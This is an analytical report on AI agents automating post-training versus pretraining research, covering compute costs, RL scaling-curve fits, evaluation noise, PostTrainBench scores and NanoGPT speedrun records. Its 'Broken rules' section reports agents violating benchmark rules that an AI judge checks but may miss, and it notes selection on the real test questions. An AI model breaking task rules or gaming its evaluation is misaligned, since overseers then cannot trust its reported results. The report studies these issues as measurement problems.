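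3. Do agents do better in post-training than in pretraining? This requires the same agents, with similar budgets, to work on both. Raw scores from the two fields aren't comparable, but researchers can ask how much human work it would take to make the same progress in each. A clear lead for post-training would be evidence against both rival views.

4. Can agents find new methods and choose good directions? One sign would be other developers adopting a method that an agent had found. Another would be agents choosing experiments that turn out better than those that experienced researchers choose with the same budget. Repeated failure would support the view that human judgement limits both fields.

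5. How much can post-training get out of a fixed base model? Developers can keep adding post-training compute and see whether scores go on rising or level off. They can also check whether the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves, even in a great many attempts. If the gains run out early, agents might automate post-training research first and still add little to AI progress until a better base model arrives.

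## What post-training experiments cost and whether small ones predict large ones

The case for automating post-training first depends heavily on experiments being cheap, but a post-training run can cost anything from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands. The smallest pretraining runs cost even less than the cheapest post-training runs. The amount researchers must spend to learn anything about a large run matters more than the lowest price.

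### The price of a small run

A PostTrainBench session lasts up to ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor for AI work. Rank and colleagues put the cost at up to about $30, based on a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour. Running the agent's own model costs extra, and this came to $4.62 in the session where Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions.

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a ten-hour session on one H100 uses about 1.4 × 10^19 operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, or 1.4 million times as many.

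A small pretraining run can cost even less than the ten-hour post-training session. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is a pretraining speed contest of the kind that Bakouch recommends for agents. Contestants train a model to a target loss on eight H100s. The model in the original version has 124 million parameters, and the first entry took 45 minutes. In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, against a previous record of 79.7. At $3 an hour for each H100, a 77-second run costs about 50 cents, and it uses less than a fiftieth of the session's computing. The official time excludes preparing the code, which takes about five minutes on a first run according to Jordan's instructions and would bring the cost to about $2.50.

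Large numbers of such runs are affordable too. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest limited mainly to the optimizer. The runs used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia processor, or about 1.4 hours each. At the H100 price, each run would cost about $4, compared with about $24 for a job in Zhou and colleagues' post-training campaign.

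Someone who post-trains a model with 4 billion parameters, though, starts with everything it learned in pretraining and may end up with a model that people can use. The contest produces a model of little use in itself, so a run is worthwhile only if its lessons carry over to larger models. Jordan concedes that some of the contest's methods probably won't. But when he used the code from October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense. The run cost $233, compared with $576 using an earlier public program. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could beat GPT-2's average over 22 tests for about $73, compared with the $43,000 he estimates OpenAI's original training run cost (quoted in Willison, 2026).

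Cheap experiments are possible outside post-training too. Post-training's advantage is that a cheap experiment can start from a capable model, but this advantage shrinks when the experiment uses a lot of reinforcement learning.

### How much reinforcement learning costs

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The total was 10,000 times as much as a PostTrainBench session uses, but only 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

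Reinforcement learning compute has probably risen as a share of pretraining compute since DeepSeek's 3.75%. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These figures don't show what share either company reached. But if a developer started at 3.75% and did ten times as much reinforcement learning on the same base model, the share would be 37.5%. Another tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 3.75 times the pretraining compute.

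*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that larger compute budgets justify giving reinforcement learning a larger share. The researchers used chess because full language models would have been too expensive. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best division of compute gave reinforcement learning 5% of a small total budget and 32% of a large one. Results from chess models of this size don't establish what share a company should choose, but the direction agrees with what companies have done.

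Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute even on tiny models. In the same study, 2,000 training steps on a model with 50 million parameters took about 160 hours on an H200. That is more than 900 times as many GPU-hours as the fastest entry in Jordan's contest, for a model less than half the size. The main reason is that the model has to generate its answers one token at a time before it can learn from them. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, 64 of the 80 processors only generated answers, and the other 16 updated the model.

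AI companies rarely publish how they divide compute between experiments and final runs. One example is the study by Khatri and colleagues, done mostly at Meta. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and its longest run took 100,000, so at least three quarters of the compute went to other runs. At the H100 price, 400,000 GPU-hours would cost $1 million or more, and the team used newer, more expensive processors. If this division is at all typical, a company that uses more compute for its final run will also want more for experiments, and agents will reach the limit of its computing power sooner.

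### Predicting a long run from its beginning

With runs this expensive, it would help to know early whether a recipe is any good. Khatri and colleagues tried to do for reinforcement learning what scaling laws do for pretraining. They took a model with 8 billion parameters, gave it some SFT, and trained it with RLVR on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times. They then fitted a curve to the average share of correct answers:

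R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the score after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Together, M and B describe how efficiently a recipe uses compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

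A recipe can be less efficient but have a higher ceiling. One example from the study is batch size, the number of answers the model writes before each update. With batches of 768, the fitted values were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and M = 2,542. With batches of 2,048, they were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909. If both runs start at a score of 30%, the formula gives 52% for the small batches and 35% for the large ones after 4,000 GPU-hours. The large batches score higher only after about 38,000 GPU-hours. An agent that stopped both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours and kept the higher-scoring one would therefore choose the recipe with the lower ceiling.

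To avoid this mistake, Khatri and colleagues compared fitted curves instead of early scores. They first tested individual choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. Then they removed one component at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and fitted a curve to the first half of each run to see if it predicted the second half. Finally, they trained with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours and predicted the result from the first 50,000.

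The predictions were close, but their accuracy depended heavily on the shape of the curve. From the same 50,000 GPU-hours, an S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, while a power law, the type of formula common in pretraining, predicted 100%. The model leveled off near 65%.

But this was a fairly easy test of the curve. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run could add no more than about three points. Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error for the ceiling at two points either way. The long run is therefore good evidence that training remained stable and levelled off where they expected, but weaker evidence that researchers can forecast a large improvement.

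Khatri and colleagues' smallest comparisons, at around 3,500 GPU-hours, would cost roughly $10,000 each at the H100 price. A company can afford many of these, but an academic group probably can't. The fits usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because scores in that phase didn't yet follow the curve. That phase alone uses 150 times the GPU-hours of a ten-hour PostTrainBench session. Such a session can show whether an agent can run reinforcement learning at all, but not which of two recipes would win in a long run.

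### Which choices raised the ceiling

Most of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tested affected efficiency more than the ceiling. The table shows some of the main results. The midpoints in it are values of M, and a higher midpoint means slower progress.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
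| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Midpoint rises from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours |
| Room for answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Midpoint rises from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours |
| A much larger model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 0.610 to 0.710 | Midpoint rises from 2,542 to 4,242 GPU-hours |
| Writing answers continuously while the model trains | Slightly higher | Much faster |
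| A different loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Large rise when tested early, little change in the full recipe | B rises from 1.77 to 2.01 in the full recipe |
| A different way of rescaling rewards | Little change | Little change |

More precise arithmetic improved results by fixing a mismatch between the program that writes the answers and the program that trains the model. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the difference. Agents might be good at finding engineering problems like this.

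The same change also shows how a small experiment can mislead. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precise arithmetic from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without it. None of the components made a clear difference to the ceiling once the others were in place. But the larger Scout model trained better with the precise arithmetic. An agent that simplified its recipe on the smaller model might have removed something that helped the larger one.

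Instability caused similar trouble. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe based on DeepSeek's did so after about 6,000. With the GSPO loss function, some runs on the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed partway through but recovered when restarted from an earlier checkpoint, while restarting didn't help on Scout. Instability often followed when 10–15% of answers were cut off for being too long, a warning sign that an agent could easily monitor.

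*MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) describes reproducing reinforcement learning faults like these on the full-size model as "prohibitively expensive". It proposes smaller copies that keep enough of the original's structure to fail in the same way, but researchers still have to discover the fault in the full-size model first.

Khatri and colleagues mainly tested whether a short run predicts a longer run of the same model. They fitted a separate curve for Scout, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours of its own run to predict its score at 45,000. A comparison of two models can't settle the separate question of whether the best recipe on a small model is also the best on a large one.

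### Where predictions hold and where they fail

Shen and colleagues tried to fit the S-shaped curve to their chess models, but most of their runs were too short. The ceiling affects the curve's shape only near the plateau, so a run that stops while scores are still rising contains almost no information about the ceiling. Only the runs on the 20-million-parameter model allowed a usable fit. For the others they used a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. A straight line works over a limited range but can't predict where scores will level off.

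They had more success predicting results from the base model. At a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and the relationship became tighter as compute increased. At the most compute they tested, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by final score (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). They found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model. A post-training team could use this to choose between base models before spending anything on reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't help them choose a recipe.

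The latest test is less encouraging for work outside mathematics, because predictions from the early part of a run held up well on mathematics tests but were unreliable on coding and planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and the straight line, then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, which gave no reason to prefer either. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off below the scores the straight line predicted.

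Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on problems from the same collection they trained on, but developers usually want a model that also improves on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that scores on individual tests were less stable than their average, so an agent should be able to predict overall progress better than progress on the particular ability it has to improve.

A better measure of performance may solve part of the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained programs to play two video games. The average game score didn't change smoothly enough with compute to be predictable, so they counted how often each program beat another's score on the same game levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings rose steadily with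 each multiplication of compute, and the ratings from small runs predicted those from runs up to 100 times as large. Other researchers could try this with language models by comparing two models question by question. But Zheng and colleagues had to leave out the smallest compute budget in one game because the trend in the best model size briefly reversed there, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

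Pretraining researchers can extrapolate much further, as long as they only want to predict loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier findings that pretraining loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude, whereas the language-model tests of reinforcement learning by Khatri and Cheng and their colleagues covered a factor of two or three. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports scaling laws for models with only a few million parameters, which earlier researchers had considered too small to be reliable. It adds that obtaining these laws takes rigorous tuning and that researchers should extrapolate with care.

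Much of this advantage disappears when pretraining researchers try to predict what a model can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) points out that as models grow, scores rise steadily on some tasks, level off on others, and get worse on a few. Predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points with a standard curve, and by 1.99 points with a neural network trained to make them. The smaller error is good enough for planning a large run, but not for choosing between two recipes that differ by a single point.

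### What noise costs

Even when a small run would be a good guide to a large one, the researcher first has to measure its result accurately. This can cost more than the training. Suppose two recipes produce models that each answer about half of all questions correctly, and the researcher tests each on n separate questions. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance difference between them, is

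√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

A common rule is to take a difference seriously if it is at least two standard errors. For a gain of 2 percentage points, one standard error must then be 0.01. Its square, 0.5/n, must be 0.0001, so each model has to answer n = 5,000 questions. One set of the American mathematics competition AIME, a popular test for reasoning models, has 30 questions, which makes two standard errors about 26 points.

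Five thousand questions is a minimum. If the true gain is exactly 2 points, chance will push the measured gain below the threshold about half the time. To detect the gain four times out of five, the researcher needs about 10,000 questions for each model.

Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones, because only the questions on which one succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If that happens on 20% of them, about 2,000 questions are enough instead of 5,000. Researchers can also reduce the number by having the model answer each question many times, as Khatri and colleagues did. This averages out the luck in individual answers, but 30 questions are still a small sample of mathematics.

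Reasoning models' long answers add to the cost. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, the model must generate 50 million tokens to answer 5,000 questions for each recipe. In Jordan's contest, the program measures the loss on about 10.5 million tokens of existing text, which the model can process much faster than it could generate that much text.

Training itself adds more noise, because two runs of the same recipe don't produce the same model. Jordan requires contestants to repeat their runs until there is less than a 1% probability that a result this good is due to luck, which is easy when a run costs 50 cents. Khatri and colleagues repeated the ScaleRL run three times to estimate their two-point margin. Each run took 16,000 GPU-hours, so the three took 48,000, nearly half as much as their longest run.

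Agents make the problem worse because they try so many changes. A change that has no effect still has about a 2.3% chance of appearing to help by two standard errors. An agent that tests 20 such changes has a 37% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, and one that tests 500 would find about 11 on average. If it keeps them all, the recipe accumulates changes that do nothing. The obvious remedy is to repeat the training runs for the changes that seemed to help and test the resulting models on new questions, which is practical if there are only a few such changes.

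## How well AI agents post-train small models

PostTrainBench is the most direct public test of whether agents can do post-training research. An agent starts with little more than a base model and a goal. When Rank and colleagues published the first results in March 2026, the best agent had closed about a third of the gap between the base models and the assistant versions released by their developers. More recent agents have closed about two thirds of that gap, although they still train each model for a single benchmark.

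### The set-up and the scoring

In each session, the agent gets one of four base models and one of seven benchmarks, and has to make the model score as high as possible on it. The models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The agent has ten hours, one H100 and unrestricted internet access, but no starter code, training data or suggested hyperparameters. It may run the scoring program on its trial models as often as it likes, but may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or fine-tune any other model.

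A full set consists of 28 sessions, one for each pairing of four models with seven benchmarks. The H100s for a full set cost up to about $840, and running Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent costs another $600 to $750. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents through three full sets and the others through one.

To get an overall score, they average the results on each benchmark over the four base models and then take a weighted average of the seven benchmarks. The weight of a benchmark is proportional to

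1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score is that of the developers' assistant versions. On function calling, the assistant versions score 85.0% and the base models 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points. On AIME, the mathematics competition, the gap is only 27.5 points, so a point there counts about three times as much. With these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points to the overall score. The base models score 7.5% overall and the assistant versions 51.1%, so an overall score S can be converted into the average share of the gap that an agent closed:

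(S − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, in percent.

| Benchmark | Weight | Base models | Base models with worked examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official assistant versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
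| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Overall | 1 | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

### How much the agents had added by March

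Claude Opus 4.6 raised the base models' overall score from 7.5% to 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap. But the base models reach 18.1% without any training when they are given worked examples, which closes 24%.

The agent's remaining lead of 5.1 points came entirely from function calling. On the other six benchmarks, its models did slightly better on two and slightly worse on four than the base models with worked examples, and the differences came to about half a point against the agent. Worked examples are a demanding baseline, because users don't want to supply them with every request and so get more use from a model that answers properly without them. They are still the better baseline for judging whether the agent taught the models anything beyond how to present an answer.

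Even the function-calling gain may come largely from learning the output format. Given a request and a function description, the model must write a call with correct syntax and exactly the right values, a strict format it can learn from example calls through SFT. On GPQA, guessing in the right format would be enough to close 60% of the gap.

Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach an overall score of about 30% fairly easily, by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, new methods, or distillation, in which a model learns from a more capable model's answers.

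In a few sessions, the agent's model scored higher than the developer's own version. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's assistant version scores 67%. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, even though Hugging Face had trained its version to use tools. On GPQA, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version.

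The GPQA result could easily be chance, since the standard error of a difference on its 448 questions is about 3 points. The differences in function calling are larger, but the agents' models specialize in that task, while the developers' models are general-purpose. Google's model, for example, also has to hold conversations, solve mathematics problems and give safe answers in many languages. An agent can sacrifice these other abilities to raise one score, and the benchmark doesn't measure the loss. The 89% score was also not typical of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which averaged 30.8% on function calling over all its sessions.

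The same problem affects the overall scores. Each assistant version is scored on all seven tests, while the agent trains seven separate models from each base, one for each test. An agent that matched the official 51.1% would therefore not have shown that it could produce a good assistant. However, the agents had much less compute than developers, who use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training.

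It isn't clear that the agents could have used more time well. They reached 10–12% after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. Some agents ended their sessions after two or three hours, and when Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before reaching ten. This suggests that compute was not yet the limit for many of these agents. In Zhou and colleagues' longer campaign, by contrast, the graphics processors were almost always busy.

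### Newer agents

Scores have risen quickly with each generation of models. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet rose from 9.9% to 16.4% and Claude Opus from 17.1% to 23.2%, a gain of about six points each. Comparing Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, with Opus 4.6, from about half a year later, exaggerates the pace because Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports more recent public results, comparing its own system for automated post-training with other agents. The table combines these results with the March figures.

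| Agent's model | Overall score | Share of the gap closed | Function calling | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 5% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% | 61.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 45% | 56.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | 48% | 76.9 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 56% | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% | 47.1 | 10.8 |
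| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% | 94.4 | 7.5 |

The progress since March goes beyond better formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, trained models that beat the base models given worked examples on all seven benchmarks. They lead by 18.1 points overall, and only 6.9 of those points come from function calling. On HumanEval, they score 64.0%, not far below the official 71.5%. Competition mathematics remains much harder for the agents, whose models score 7.5% on AIME against an official 29.2%.

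The order of the leading agents is less certain than the general rise. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven benchmarks but almost completely failed at function calling. If it had matched Sol there, its overall score would have been about 38.3%, the highest in the table. Scores also vary between runs. In March, Claude Opus 4.5's overall score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points over three runs, more than the difference between Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

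### Broken rules and how far to trust the scores

An AI judge checks the code from each session, and a session that breaks the rules gets the untrained base model's score. In a later round of testing, Rank and colleagues counted 23 violations by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second overall, had none.

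Because of the penalty, a low score can reflect either poor work or disqualification. Eight of Opus 4.6's violations were on HumanEval, where it had twelve sessions. If each violation was in a different session, two thirds of its HumanEval sessions counted as no progress. This may be why it averaged 24.7% there, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.4%.

Violations that the judge misses make an agent look better than it is. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can err in both directions, and expect violations to become harder to detect as agents become more capable. If they are right, the scores of the best agents will become the least trustworthy. Testing the finished models on new questions that no agent could have found online would remove much of this doubt.

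Agents can also gain an advantage without breaking any rules. They are allowed to test trial models on the real questions, so an agent that keeps its best-scoring model is partly selecting for luck, especially on AIME, which has only 30 questions. *TrainExplorer* tests the chosen model three more times and reports the average. This reduces the effect of luck on individual answers, but the agent has still chosen the model that suits those particular questions.

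### Better tools for the same models

An agent's scaffold, the program that runs its model, can affect its score as much as a new generation of the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, barely above the score of the untrained base models. Gemini 3 Pro lost about three points in the switch to OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both scaffolds. Several teams have since built scaffolds specifically for post-training.

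*AutoTrainess*, from June 2026, replaces much of the agent's freedom with fixed procedures based on how experienced engineers work. The agent goes through a cycle of four steps:

1. It reviews earlier results, identifies the main problem, and states what the next experiment should change and what would count as success.
2. It selects and builds training data, then checks the data for errors, duplicates, overlap with the test and mismatches with the test's format. If the data fail, it goes back and repairs them or looks for a different source.
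3. It trains the model with one standard training library. For SFT, it must do a small trial run first. It may use reinforcement learning only if recent results support it, and it has to specify the reward.
4. It runs the benchmark's real scoring program, examines 15 randomly chosen answers, and classifies the main failures as problems with the data, the training or the answer format. It then adds the result to a log.

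GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% overall with these tools and 23.2% without them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, gained more, going from 12.1% to 19.6%. The tools seem to help mainly by preventing mistakes. Without the evaluation tools, 22.8% of the agent's evaluation commands failed, compared with 7.6% when it had them. Even with all the tools, the agent trained and tested 111 models and found only seven improvements worth keeping.

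The size of GPT-5.4's gain from the tools is uncertain. Without them, it scored 23.2% in the team's own run on an H20, whereas Rank and colleagues had measured 20.2% on an H100, a more powerful Nvidia processor. These two measurements of nearly the same agent differ by about three points, and the tools added less than four. Removing just one kind of tool also lowered the score more than removing all of them. On Qwen3-4B, the agent scored 32.6% with all the tools and 26.7% with none, but 20.2% without the training tools, 24.0% without the evaluation tools, and 24.1% without planning and logging. Either the tools work well only in combination or these scores are very noisy.

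*TrainExplorer* describes a system designed to broaden an agent's choices, since agents left to themselves seldom change strategy. The system uses a library that researchers built from more than 300 papers on training data and training methods. At the start of a session, a planning agent searches the library for approaches that suit the benchmark, the base model and the time available. Three other agents then work in a loop. One proposes a change, another writes the code and runs the experiment, and a critic compares the result with the earlier version, including which questions the model now gets right or wrong.

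Each experiment changes only one part of the recipe. Suppose an agent adds worked-out reasoning to its training data and also changes how it packs the examples together. If the score rises by four points, the agent can't tell which change helped, and it may keep one that did harm. If it makes one change at a time, it can attribute any difference in score to that change, apart from noise. This takes more runs, which is practical when each one is short.

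The system scored 39.0% with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the highest result in the comparison, and closed 72% of the gap. The same model scored 31.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose scaffold. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% when it could change several parts at once. Planning and changing one part at a time therefore both seem to help. However, the system's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only 2.8 points, which could be due to variation between runs.

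The most striking effect of tools in the comparison comes from ANDES, which lets an agent generate training data on request and returns a diagnostic report. GLM-4.7 scored 33.4% with ANDES. In March, the same model had scored 7.5% in OpenCode, the same score as the untrained base models. Different teams obtained the two results, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. But the difference suggests that some agents scored poorly in March more because of their tools than because of the limits of their models.

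None of these systems has shown that agents can handle large-scale reinforcement learning. In March, every agent relied mainly on SFT, and only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning with automatic checks, always after a first round of SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in a third of its sessions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. The newer system's planning agent can also propose reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, it tried both SFT and reinforcement learning, while Claude Code kept adjusting its SFT data without further gains. But ten hours on one H100 is far too little for the long runs that Khatri and colleagues studied.

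A larger budget can close the gap completely, as it did on average in Zhou and colleagues' campaign. So part of the remaining gap on PostTrainBench is probably due to the ten-hour limit, even if many agents in March didn't use all of it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna

In the best-known case outside a benchmark, OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, had post-trained GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model. Luna is a commercial product that has to do many things well, so post-training it is closer to the work of an AI company than any PostTrainBench session is.

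According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents. The researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable graphics processors, start the training program and check that everything was running correctly. At the launch, OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

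Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later clarified that most of the configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol itself. Sol adapted it to the smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have "taken two staff researchers maybe an extra two weeks", and still called it "a huge deal".

By Liu's account, this was mainly a matter of running a given recipe, the most modest kind of automation. People had already chosen the data, the methods and the order of the stages, which PostTrainBench leaves to the agent. The automation still saved up to four weeks of one person's work, and it could save time again because developers have to adjust their settings for each new base model. But this estimate doesn't show whether Luna turned out better or worse than if researchers had done the job.

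Outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's main safety document for the GPT-5.6 models, doesn't mention Sol's part in training Luna. It would have been a natural place to say how often researchers intervened and what they checked before the run began.

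OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives broader evidence that the company's researchers rely on agents. During internal testing, researchers' average daily use of model output was more than twice the highest level with GPT-5.5, and over six months the share of research compute that went to running coding models grew a hundredfold. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress. Its internal tests, which include a shortened PostTrainBench, measure ability more directly. In August 2026, after testing two updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged that neither reached the level of AI self-improvement that its safety rules class as High.

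## How the same agents do on pretraining research

Agents' success at post-training small models is evidence that post-training research will be automated first only if the same agents do worse at pretraining research. Most of the public evidence on pretraining comes from the NanoGPT speed contest, where agents have set a few records but usually recover only a small part of what people have achieved. In July 2026, OpenAI also published scores for the same models on small tests of both kinds of research. The models came much closer to the human result in post-training, but the human result there was easier to approach.

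### Two years of the NanoGPT contest

Contestants race to train a model on eight H100s to a loss of 3.28, measured on unseen web text. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants may change the model's architecture, the optimizer or the low-level programs that run on the chips. The code for each record is public, so the next contestant can build on it.

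In April 2026, METR published an analysis of the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR classified every record by where its main idea came from and how deep the idea was. Ideas taken directly from a paper or a software library made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it another 3 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or switching to a new library, made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas made it a further 1.5 times faster or so.

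An agent could therefore have contributed a lot to this contest without inventing anything. But many of the easy imports came early, while contestants were catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An agent that starts from a recent record therefore has a harder job than the early contestants.

The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer. It treats the change that a training step would make to each layer as a matrix and makes it about equally strong in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate. Developers have since used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. This shows that a method from a tiny pretraining contest can matter at full scale, although people rather than agents found this one.

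### Records credited to agents

AI agents share credit with people for four of the 77 records in the contest's official history. All four records date from late 2025 or early 2026, and each agent was built specifically for this sort of research.

| Record | Agent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | How the processors share the work, and the control of connections that skip layers |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one low-level program |
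| 69 | Aster | How a low-level program reads and writes memory |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter pieces of text early in training |

Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four records are too few and a random sample of recent human records would look similar.

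METR also lists reasons for caution about the agents' part in these records. The history doesn't show how much people guided the agents, how many attempts failed, or how much compute the agents used. The agents' models may also have learned the relevant ideas in training. An agent that starts from the latest record can't copy the next one from public code, because no one has set it yet, but it is harder to rule out that the agent is repeating an idea from a published paper. This is a serious problem for measuring how original agents are, but it matters less for measuring how much they speed up research, since people borrow from papers too.

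Agents have set more records since METR's count. An AI system from a company called Recursive produced the 77.34-second run that Wang reported in June, which cut the previous record by 3%. Two general-purpose coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, carried out Prime Intellect's roughly 10,000 runs. They worked on the track limited mainly to the optimizer, which counts training steps instead of time. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Claude reached the target in 2,930, a reduction of 2%. By comparison, the main contest's record fell by a fifth in three months of 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

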